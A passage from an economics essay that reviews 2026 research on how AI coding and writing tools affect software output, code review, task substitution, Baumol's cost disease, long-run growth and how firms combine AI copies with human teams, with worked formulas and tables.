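|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues put this down to the human work needed at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort that goes into the next. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, and at 0.25 more code is a very poor replacement for somebody's time to review it. If the code reaching a stage grows by a factor of A while human effort there stays the same, the stage's output grows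 by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage's output depends on the amount of code it receives. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If θ is 0.4, a value chosen only for illustration, twice as much code raises output by 15%, and ten times as much raises it by 19%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add. Amdahl's law allowed a gain of 67% in the 100-hour project because the coders could spend their saved hours on other work. Demirer and colleagues keep human effort at the later stages fixed in this calculation, which they acknowledge is a significant simplification.

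The drop from commits to releases doesn't prove that human reviewers were the obstacle. If AI uses more lines than a person would for the same purpose, 17 times as many lines is much less than 17 times as much useful code. Inflated counts at the early stages would make the drop look steeper and the elasticity lower than they are. Developers may also start using an agent because they are about to begin a big project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on earlier activity and running the same comparison on coding tools without AI. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

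They then looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen sharply since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of them. These are marketplace-wide trends with no comparison group, so they can't show what AI caused. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Either way, faster reviewers alone would not turn more code into more software that people use.

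*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company in much more detail, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending on AI tools. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The later pull requests were also larger, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

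The raw figure of 2.09 includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and his colleagues also compared each developer's output with her own earlier output and with her coworkers' output in the same month, which gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46. They think even 1.46 is better read as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was so well suited to AI. They didn't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

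The scarce resource was people's attention. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The company's spending on its main AI coding tool reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, which is probably less than half an hour of an engineer's time costs.

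Yet review didn't stop output from doubling, because the company could relax it. Review was therefore only a partial bottleneck. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to completion. He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, they were no more likely to submit a repair than a new feature to the same project. If quality held up, some of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain.

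Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, although people may have read some without leaving a comment.

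### Have firms just not reorganised yet?

Optimists about AI can reply that firms are pushing far more code through a process designed for human programmers, and that the bottleneck will disappear when firms redesign that process. The precedent, as He and colleagues point out, is that companies' large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only when the companies also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

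Some of their own findings support this. Developers' output was 1.51 times its earlier level three months after they started using AI, 1.55 times after six months and 1.99 times after nine. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect may have been zero. Older projects keep old ways of working, but newer ones also use more modern technology, which may suit AI better.

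Reviewers are already changing how they work, too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved most attention. This could give reviewers the kind of warning that Gans found so valuable. But 89% checked whether the AI's comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid, so AI review also adds some checking work.

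Waiting to see whether releases catch up won't settle the matter, because the models keep improving at the same time. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of new models from that of growing experience. When they added a made-up model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it seemed to raise output as much as the real ones. If releases rise in 2027, either better models or better organisation could plausibly explain it.

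Experiments could help show whether the delay comes from how work is organised or from a lasting limit in the human steps. A software company could give some teams, chosen at random, more reviewers while every team kept the same AI. If those teams released more, review was holding them back; if not, the obstacle is elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what to build or in finding users. Other teams could keep the same AI and the same number of people but redesign the work, with better automated tests and clear rules about which changes need a person's approval. If their releases caught up with their commits, the delay was mostly organisational. If a wide gap between commits and releases remained after two or three years, the human steps would look like a lasting limit for that generation of AI.

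The company would also need to find out whether relaxed review was causing faults that would appear later. It could have experienced engineers check a random sample of the changes that only an AI had approved, and it could record the faults that appeared in the rest over a year or more. The company could safely do less reviewing if the engineers found few serious faults, but if they found many, it would have to weigh the cost of repairing them against the extra output.

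## How much the whole economy gains when only some tasks are automated

A company that runs short of code reviewers can hire them away from other companies, but this doesn't give the whole economy any more reviewers. How much the economy gains from cheap code and text depends on how well code and text can substitute for other work that is in short supply, and on whether the people who used to code and write can do that work instead.

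### How well one task makes up for another

Economists often describe production as a combination of many tasks. A common formula for combining their outputs, Y₁ to Yₙ, has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + … + αₙYₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The α's measure how important each task is and add up to 1. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to the others, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the others. Demirer and colleagues used the same formula for the stages of software production.

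In a hypothetical economy with two equally important tasks, coding and nursing, the output of each starts at 1 and only coding output increases. Total output then depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two tasks.

| σ | Output with ten times as much coding | Output with unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | Unlimited |
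| 2 | 4.33 | Unlimited |

At σ = 0, the economy needs coding and nursing in fixed proportions, so extra code adds nothing. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which was used to calculate the overall scores for the AI and its human partner. Whenever σ is below 1, more code can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 1 there is no limit, but an economy without any nursing would still produce nothing. Above 1, the economy could produce output with code alone.

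σ also determines how coding's share of spending changes when coding gets cheaper. If σ is below 1, people buy more coding, but not enough to make up for the lower price, so its share falls. At 1 the share stays the same, and above 1 it grows.

### What free coding and writing would be worth

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks free, and these tasks used to account for a share s of all costs. In a competitive market, a group's share of costs equals its share of the sum inside the brackets. The other tasks therefore contribute (1 − s)Y^ρ to that sum. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so the contribution of the free tasks shrinks to zero as their output grows without limit. If the output of the other tasks stays the same, this leaves

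(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ

and output rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive this formula to find out what fully automating software would do for GDP. It treats the people who used to do the free tasks as idle. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, and do them as well as the people already there, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs. Output then rises by that factor as well, which makes the total gain

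(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.5, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.5, freed inputs move | σ = 0.3, freed inputs idle | σ = 0.3, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| One third | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

The value of people being able to move into the gaps AI leaves is the difference in output between when they move and when they stay idle. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for less of another, so tasks that AI does for free add nothing to output if the people freed from them stay idle. If those people move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. A firm gets this gain only if its coders can do the other work.

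Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and in the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that infinite software would make Americans only 2% richer. But the 2% comes from the output of the publishing industry, which includes packaged software, books and newspapers and excludes the work of programmers at banks and retailers. An AI that excels at coding and writing would affect a larger share of costs. If that share were 10%, the gain at σ = 0.5 would range from 11% if workers stayed in the automated tasks to 23% if they moved to other tasks.

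Jones and Tonetti also consider an AI that does all cognitive work. They assume this work earns a third of GDP, or half of what all workers earn. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth if the workers the AI replaces stay idle, and by 78% if all labor and other resources move to the remaining tasks.

The larger figure is too high, because a copywriter may make a poor electrician and an office block can't quickly be turned into a power station. Suppose that cognitive work, other human work, and machines and buildings each account for a third of costs, and σ is 0.5. Making cognitive work free raises output by 50% if the office workers stay idle. If they move to other human work and are half as good at it as the existing workers, output rises by 80%. If they are just as good, it doubles. Retraining that makes them only half as good would therefore bring 60% of the benefit of perfect retraining.

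Whether people move makes an even bigger difference in a calculation from Jones's published article. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal where the article appeared, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs, and by 138% if the replaced inputs could all move to the other half of the economy. The 19% figure matches the formula with idle workers at σ = 0.2.

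All of these gains are one-off increases in the level of output, but they could still feel like a boom. A 50% gain spread over ten years would add about four percentage points a year to growth.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written. Musicians' wages have to rise anyway, or musicians would leave for industries where productivity is growing. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Baumol's cost disease is this tendency for work whose productivity grows slowly to become relatively expensive and, if people keep wanting it, to take up a growing share of the economy.

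The two-task economy from the first table develops cost disease if its workers can move between tasks. Suppose σ is 0.5 and half of the workers code at first. If coders become 100 times as productive, the share of workers who code falls to 9%, and total output becomes 3.3 times as large. An hour of nursing then costs 100 times as much, measured in code, as it did before. People are still better off on average, because the economy produces 18 times as much code and 1.8 times as much nursing. But a further tenfold improvement in coding would raise output by only 14%.

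Computers are the best real example of an input that improved enormously. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing power than in 2000 but pay a smaller share of their income for it, as expected if σ is below 1.

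This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but weak evidence of how far below. If the relative price of computing had fallen to a hundredth of its 2000 level and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have fallen from 4.3% to about 0.2% with σ at 0.3. With σ at 0.9, it would have fallen to 2.8%, much closer to the actual figure. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the actual figure with a low σ, because computers kept taking over new tasks, each of which raised their share. Both explanations fit the fall, but they have very different implications for AI. At σ = 0.9, free cognitive work would multiply output 38 times even if every office worker stayed idle.

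### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate what automation did for the American economy after 1950. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms switch to a machine when it becomes even slightly cheaper than a person. The tasks, however, are poor substitutes for one another.

The switch itself brings almost no gain, because the machine and the person cost the same at that moment. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person would have. Jones and Tonetti express this with a formula for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra workers and equipment:

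productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income) × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks plus everything else that affects productivity. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are roughly

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

On these figures, nearly all the growth came from using machines that improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

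To estimate people's improvement, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

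They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over another task after 1950. Private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth. Further improvements would hardly have mattered, because machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did and the cost of those tasks would have fallen to almost nothing. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated half of later growth in retail trade and software, 57% in car manufacturing and 20% in computer manufacturing. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future*, a summary of a talk from February 2026, gives a figure of "around half" for all past growth. That fits several of these industries but is much too low for the private sector as a whole.

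The 87% estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. It becomes 57% if σ is 0.1 and 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If ChatGPT overestimated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Automation may still have mattered a lot in that case, but this method could no longer show that it did.

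The estimates also assume that, on average, machines take over the tasks at which people are least productive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, which Narayanan says nobody has tested. Jones and Tonetti think their own assumption can be tested, and it should be, because without it their figures are no longer reliable minimums.

### Why faster growth takes so long to arrive

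The formula for moving workers explains why a century of automation hasn't made growth speed up. With σ at 0.3 and machines that are practically free, halving the share of tasks left to people multiplies output by 2.7, whether that share falls from 100% to 50% or from 10% to 5%. If the share falls by a steady 1.7% a year, it halves every 41 years and output grows by about 2.4% a year. Growth speeds up only if the share falls faster.

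In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines more than people. Machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more ideas. New ideas become harder to find as their number grows, which holds the process back.

In one simulation, machines across the economy keep improving as they have in private business. Growth rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the tasks. This impossible result shows only that the model omits limits such as land and energy.

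Each simulation has three versions: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In the slow simulation, the three versions look the same for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything, but falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve, if 3% of the tasks stay human. So whether AI ever masters the last few tasks makes a large difference to growth in the long run, but little difference in the next few decades.

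The size of the simulated gains has changed considerably between versions of the model, though the large gains arrive late in all of them. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and found that income in 2060 would be 19% above the old trend, compared with 13% in the March paper. By May, Jones was reporting 13% growth in the fast simulation, up from just under 10%.

### Is σ really that low?

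Jones and Tonetti's slow path depends on tasks being poor substitutes for one another, which means a low elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ). They cite a review of many earlier estimates that arrives at an average of 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms' decisions to move tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti argue that substitution between the tasks themselves must be harder, so the estimates are upper limits for σ. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for the stages of software production also suggests that tasks are poor substitutes, although inflated counts of code may have made it too low.

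All of these estimates come from fairly ordinary changes in prices and quantities, so we can't use them to predict how people would behave if a third of all work became free and stayed free for decades. Builders, for example, might switch to wiring that arrives in finished panels and needs little of an electrician's time. Adjustments like this would raise σ, but they take years to develop.

Jones and Tonetti's choice of σ has changed from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and to 0.2 in the version that the blogger Bayesian Investor discussed in July. These changes cut the gain from free cognitive work from 50% to 19% and then 11% if displaced workers stay idle, and from 125% to 78% and then 66% if workers and equipment can move freely. The gain is much less sensitive to σ when people can change jobs, so studies of how well displaced office workers do in other work may be more useful for forecasting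 than another estimate of σ.

### How fast could machines take over the rest?

Bayesian Investor thinks growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040, because machines will take over human tasks much sooner than Jones and Tonetti expect. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the split of income between capital and labour is stable, growth is roughly the rate at which people improve plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, 30% growth requires x to be about 21%, twelve times the historical rate. The tasks left to people would then halve roughly every three and a half years.

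This is conceivable if one capable system can learn most kinds of work. The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago, when learning one task began to help systems with others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. The blogger also cites METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and claims that the trend will extend to physical work.

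The argument depends mostly on the claim about physical work, which METR's tasks, mainly in software and research, don't test. Bayesian Investor expects robots to be able to do general labour as well as a typical person by around the end of the decade, and thinks fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle. If that is right, robots could soon fill many of the gaps that a coding and writing AI leaves. If AI stays worse than people at some tasks, x falls towards zero once machines have taken over all the others, and growth slows again, however good the machines are at the work they do.

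Jones answers with historical examples. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. In 2005, self-driving cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, but people still do most of the driving more than 20 years later. These cases give reason to expect a delay between a successful demonstration and widespread use, but they can't show that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did. Software reaches its users over existing networks, while electricity needed new power stations and redesigned factories.

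### Is past automation a good guide?

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, even as electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet spread. Anyone who expects AI to speed up growth has to explain why none of these did. One possibility, which Jones calls pessimistic, is that each invention only kept growth from slowing down, and that AI will do the same for a while.

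In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but doubts that we can learn much about AI from it, since a growth economist could have built it ten years ago. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task at once, but Coey argues that inventors have strong reasons to work on the tasks that delay all the others. For example, if every law firm had unlimited drafts and too few people to check them, anyone who could automate the checking would get rich.

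This criticism is right about the model, but it weakens the forecast less than it seems to. Inventors in the past also worked on expensive bottlenecks, so the historical rate of 1.7% a year already reflects much of that work. But the incentive would be stronger if a few tasks limited most of the economy, and the model leaves out inventors' response to it. Even strong incentives don't guarantee success. Nursing and teaching have been expensive for decades, and machines have taken over little of the work.

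Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do each task, alongside people and ordinary machines. Investment could then increase the number of workers much faster than the population grows. This would remove the main limit on growth if the AI were general, but not if it excelled only at coding and writing, because millions of extra digital workers would all be good at the tasks that are already cheap. They would help elsewhere only if enough of them could do a scarce task tolerably well, even at a higher cost than the work they do best.

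Coey also objects that the model doesn't let people and machines share a task, although many people use AI this way. A nurse might use AI to write up her notes and spot early warning signs, and so care for more patients. Jones and Tonetti deal with this by splitting a partly automated task into smaller ones, such as writing up notes, which a machine would do, and comforting a patient, which a person would still do. This works if the parts are easy to separate. In the strong bundles that Garicano and colleagues describe, the parts are not easy to separate, and AI might make people better at the tasks that limit output. In that case, Jones and Tonetti's model would underestimate AI's benefits.

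### Does the economy need the last tasks?

Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on, and believes that the others won't hold growth back.

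With σ below 1, the formula makes every task essential, so it implies that an economy without professional sport would produce nothing, which is false. Firms can also drop or reduce a step that becomes too expensive. The company that He and colleagues studied had people review a much smaller share of its code, and its output of pull requests still doubled. Jones and Tonetti's model allows new ways of doing a task but keeps the list of tasks fixed, so it can't represent a firm that decides to do without one.

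The gain also depends on which kind of output is measured. If robots could mine the materials for other robots, build them and maintain them, the number of robots could grow very fast even if people still had to teach kindergarten. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that research and new equipment use the same mix of tasks as everything else, so that every human task slows down the production of machines. That assumption is too strong, since a chip factory needs electricians but not kindergarten teachers.

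But if parents want a person to look after their children, and patients want a person beside them at night, a larger share of their spending will go to that care as everything else gets cheaper. Baumol's cost disease would then limit the growth of living standards, because an economy could produce a thousand times as many machines and still have only a few more hours of human care for each patient.

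Bayesian Investor expects weak links to remain after 2030, but thinks they will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. Conversable Economist adds land, natural resources and the time organisations and governments need to adapt. Most of these would limit both general and specialised systems. A specialised system also creates a shortage of people who can do the work it does badly, which firms can ease by training and reassigning the people it frees.

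## How firms combine uneven AI with people

How much work people keep depends on whether firms use people, AI or a mixture, and on whether those firms grow or stay small. Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model these choices for any number of skills and illustrate them with their small economy of coding and writing.

### An economy of fourteen people

Each person in the example has scores for coding, writing and coordination, which is the ability to work with others without output falling as the team grows.

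| Role | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writer | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is its team score, which is again a harmonic mean. Coders or writers on their own score 1.8, a balanced team of both scores 5, and a coordinator alone scores 1.

Output also depends on the firm's size. People get more done when they divide up the work, but in a larger firm they spend more time in meetings and lose more information whenever work changes hands. In a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination c, output per worker is

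L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of coordinating, and it keeps shrinking output per worker as long as c is below 1. Growing stops paying when the proportional gain from one more worker, 1.75/(1+m)², equals the proportional loss, (1−c)/(1+m). The best size is therefore

m = 1.75/(1−c) − 1

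The formula gives six for coders and writers. It doesn't include competence, so better coding makes a firm more productive but not larger.

Six coders produce 21.8 units if they work separately and 29.8 in one firm. Two such firms produce 59.5. Replacing half the coders with writers, so that each firm has three of each, raises the total to 165.3. Merging these two firms into one firm of twelve would lower output by about 4%, to 158.9, so in this example firms can be well above their best size without losing much output.

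A coordinator would score lowest on any test of individual skill. Adding one to a balanced team of six lowers the team's competence from 5 to 4.4, but raises its coordination from 0.75 to 0.78 and its best size from six to seven. Each coordinator adds about 8.3 units of output, more than three times what she would produce alone.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't describe real firms. Imas and colleagues chose the coordination scores themselves, and they admit that the output formula is somewhat ad hoc.

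### Why a team can beat a better AI

Imas and colleagues then let firms run any number of identical copies of an AI at a cost of 1 each. The number of people is fixed, and anyone who doesn't work gets the equivalent of 0.25. Firms can sell in a very large market, where everything the fourteen people can make sells for 0.30 a unit, or in a niche market, where the price falls to zero once firms sell 200 units.

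The first AI considered, called minimal AGI, is exactly as good as the average person working alone. It scores 1.69 in both coding and writing and 0.78 in coordination. AI firms have about seven copies, and each copy makes 4.9 units, while people in a balanced team make 13.8 each. To match them, an AI with the same coordination score would need about 4.7 in both coding and writing, nearly three times the average person's score.

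Imas and colleagues call this advantage of varied teams "mosaic intelligence". Identical copies of an AI can't have it, so comparing the AI with one person at a time underestimates the competition it faces.

The AI lowers pay even for people it can't outperform. Each copy makes 4.9 units at a cost of about 0.20 per unit, which pushes the price in the large market below its previous level of 0.30. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30.

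### AI that codes and writes better than anyone

Next, Imas and colleagues raise the AI's coding and writing to 12, well above the best person's 9, and leave its coordination at 0.78. This "supercompetent" AI is their closest case to one that excels at coding and writing but falls short elsewhere. The match is loose because the AI coordinates worse than the two coordinators but slightly better than the coders and writers.

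Each copy now makes 35.2 units, and the cost per unit falls below 0.03. AI firms still have about seven copies each, because the best firm size depends only on coordination. The twelve specialists move to the niche market, where their two firms make 165 of the 181 units sold. The coordinators work with AI in the large market and now earn more than the specialists (0.48 compared with 0.39).

A firm will pay a coordinator as much as she saves it in AI copies:

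1/12 + (0.97 − 0.78) × ln(1 + 7) ≈ 0.08 + 0.39

She earns 0.08 for her coding and writing, which are a twelfth as good as the AI's, and 0.39 for coordinating better than the AI in a firm of seven. If the AI became even better at coding and writing, the 0.08 would shrink towards zero, but she would keep the 0.39. The specialists' pay would keep falling, and they would be better off not working once the AI's skills reached about 19.

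Both groups also depend on AI being fairly expensive, because pay in this example is proportional to the cost of running a copy. If that cost halved, coordinators would be worth 0.24 and specialists 0.20, so all fourteen people would rather take the 0.25. The price of a given level of AI ability has tended to fall quickly, so this is a serious weakness in the result that everyone stays employed.

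In this example, the AI's weaker coordination is a shortfall rather than a hole. Two human coordinators can't serve every AI firm, but firms without one still produce at less than a tenth of the old price. The example could hardly contain a hole, because it includes only two productive skills and the AI excels at both. It leaves out skills like winning a client's trust and finding out what an absent colleague knows.

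### When the AI lacks a skill the firm needs

Imas and colleagues also give some small examples in which the AI's skills are uneven. In one, people score 2 at one skill and 1 at another, the AI scores 1 and 2, and a copy of the AI costs as much as a person. Either alone has a competence of 1.33, but an equal mix has a competence of 1.5, so every firm employs people and AI in equal numbers.

In another example, people score 1 on the first skill and 2 on the second. The AI scores 1.5 on the first and starts at 1 on the second, where it gradually improves. By the paper's formula, firms are about two thirds human at the start and 43% human when the AI's second skill reaches 1.25. When it reaches 1.5, firms stop employing people, although people are still a third better at that skill. Replacing a copy of the AI with a person would then raise the firm's second skill but lower its first by the same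 amount, leaving the two unbalanced.

Firms can also stop employing people while the AI is still worse than they are at coordination. In another example, the AI is twice as good as people at every task, but people coordinate better, at 0.95. Firms stop employing them once the AI's coordination reaches 0.88.

Combining AI with people gains little when the AI has a severe weakness, as in the earlier example of an AI at (12, 12, 1) and people at (4, 4, 4). If a copy of the AI costs as much as a person and both coordinate equally well, the best mix is about 35% AI and 65% people. That mix has a competence of 4.7, which is 18% more than people achieve alone.

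The gain is so small partly because averaging skills assumes that everyone spends equal time on every skill. A sensible manager would assign coding and writing to the AI and the third skill to people. Slightly more than half the workforce would then be AI, and output per worker would be 94% higher than with people alone.

In a separate version of their model, Imas and colleagues let firms assign people and AI to the tasks that suit each. In their example, people score 100 on each of 100 tasks, while the AI scores 200 on half of them and 10 on the rest. Firms use the AI for the half it does better and people for the rest, as long as a person costs between half as much and ten times as much as a copy of the AI.

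A firm's gain depends heavily on whether it can split its jobs, as the difference between 18% and 94% shows. The firm gets most of the larger gain if its jobs are easy to split, which Garicano and colleagues call weak bundles, and much less if they are strong bundles, which are hard to split.

### When AI coordinates better than people

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why one giant firm doesn't employ everyone. In the model of Imas and colleagues, this is because coordination is below 1. The best size for an AI firm rises from seven copies when coordination is 0.78 to 34 at 0.95 and 174 at 0.99. Above 1 there is no best size, because each copy produces more as the firm grows.

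One giant AI firm then takes over the large market, even if its AI is no better at coding and writing than the average person. All the specialists still work in the niche market, but the coordinators have little left to do. The table compares the pay of both groups at each stage. Imas and colleagues call AI with coordination above 1 "supercooperative", and they call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it also beats everyone at both skills.

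| Stage | AI's coding and writing | AI's coordination | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay | Coordinators employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 2 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 |

All twelve specialists have work at every stage. The 0.97 is possible because the model allows fractions of firms.

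Imas and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold could change completely after an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect. But the formula implies that a firm just above the threshold gains very little from being large. At a coordination of 1.05, a large firm would have to become about a million times larger to double its output per copy, compared with about three times larger at 1.60. Small costs that the formula omits could easily keep a giant firm from forming at 1.05. Imas and colleagues mention regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI providers as likely obstacles, and stress that the model is not a forecast.

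Coordination also influences whether people lose their jobs gradually or suddenly, because it helps determine whether they work alongside AI or in separate firms.

### How well AI agents work together now

Current AI agents seem to be well below the threshold. In September 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how results improve as more agents work on a problem. Imas and colleagues infer a coordination value of 0.48 to 0.68 from his estimates, which means that doubling the number of agents increases output by about 40% to 60%. In their formula, an AI firm would then have two to five copies, instead of the seven they assume for minimal AGI.

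Imas and colleagues point out that this probably understates the value of AI teams, because a main reason to use many agents is to finish sooner. Adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer, but this may not hold for very long jobs. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens (pieces of words) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that it has to condense its earlier work, and Ord guesses in an online comment that longer reasoning then helps less. If he is right, the usual measurements understate how well dividing a very long job among several agents compares with giving it to one.

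Older studies found more serious problems. According to Imas and colleagues, Cemri and co-authors reported in 2025 that teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because the agents worked at cross purposes, lost information when passing on work or didn't check the work properly. The failure rates alone don't show how much harm teamwork did, since a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks. Kim and co-authors gave better evidence on this in 2025, finding that adding agents lowered performance by 39% to 70% on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Agents working without coordination also made errors up to 17.2 times worse. Both studies predate the 2026 models, which are much better at long tasks, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

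Two more recent papers found that larger teams of agents can help. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs and proves them correct by dividing the work into smaller goals for several agents. In tests with agents that shared their progress, extra computing power was better used to expand the existing team than to run a second, independent one, until the team had made about 1,200 calls to the AI model. The limit was about 22 calls when the agents worked in sequence.

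*Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested chains of up to 64 agents on problems from HMMT, a student mathematics competition. Each agent passes on its reasoning step by step, so the next can start before it has finished, as on an assembly line. With A agents taking S steps each, this should be faster than running them one after another by a factor of

A × S / (S + A − 1)

The measured times followed this pattern. For 64 agents with 64 steps each, the formula gives a factor of 32. Accuracy also rose with the number of agents and steps, to 73.5% in that largest case.

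Both tests use problems with definite right answers, and WybeCoder's agents can prove that each part of a program works. AI is already strongest at work that can be checked like this. A team preparing a merger has no such test for whether one agent has misunderstood the client, and the mistake can spread to all of the others' work. *AgentFugue* (2026), which lets agents share short notes while working on the same task, identifies this as an unsolved problem. The notes have to be reliable enough to stop misleading ideas from spreading, but sharing too much would make all the agents approach the task in the same way.

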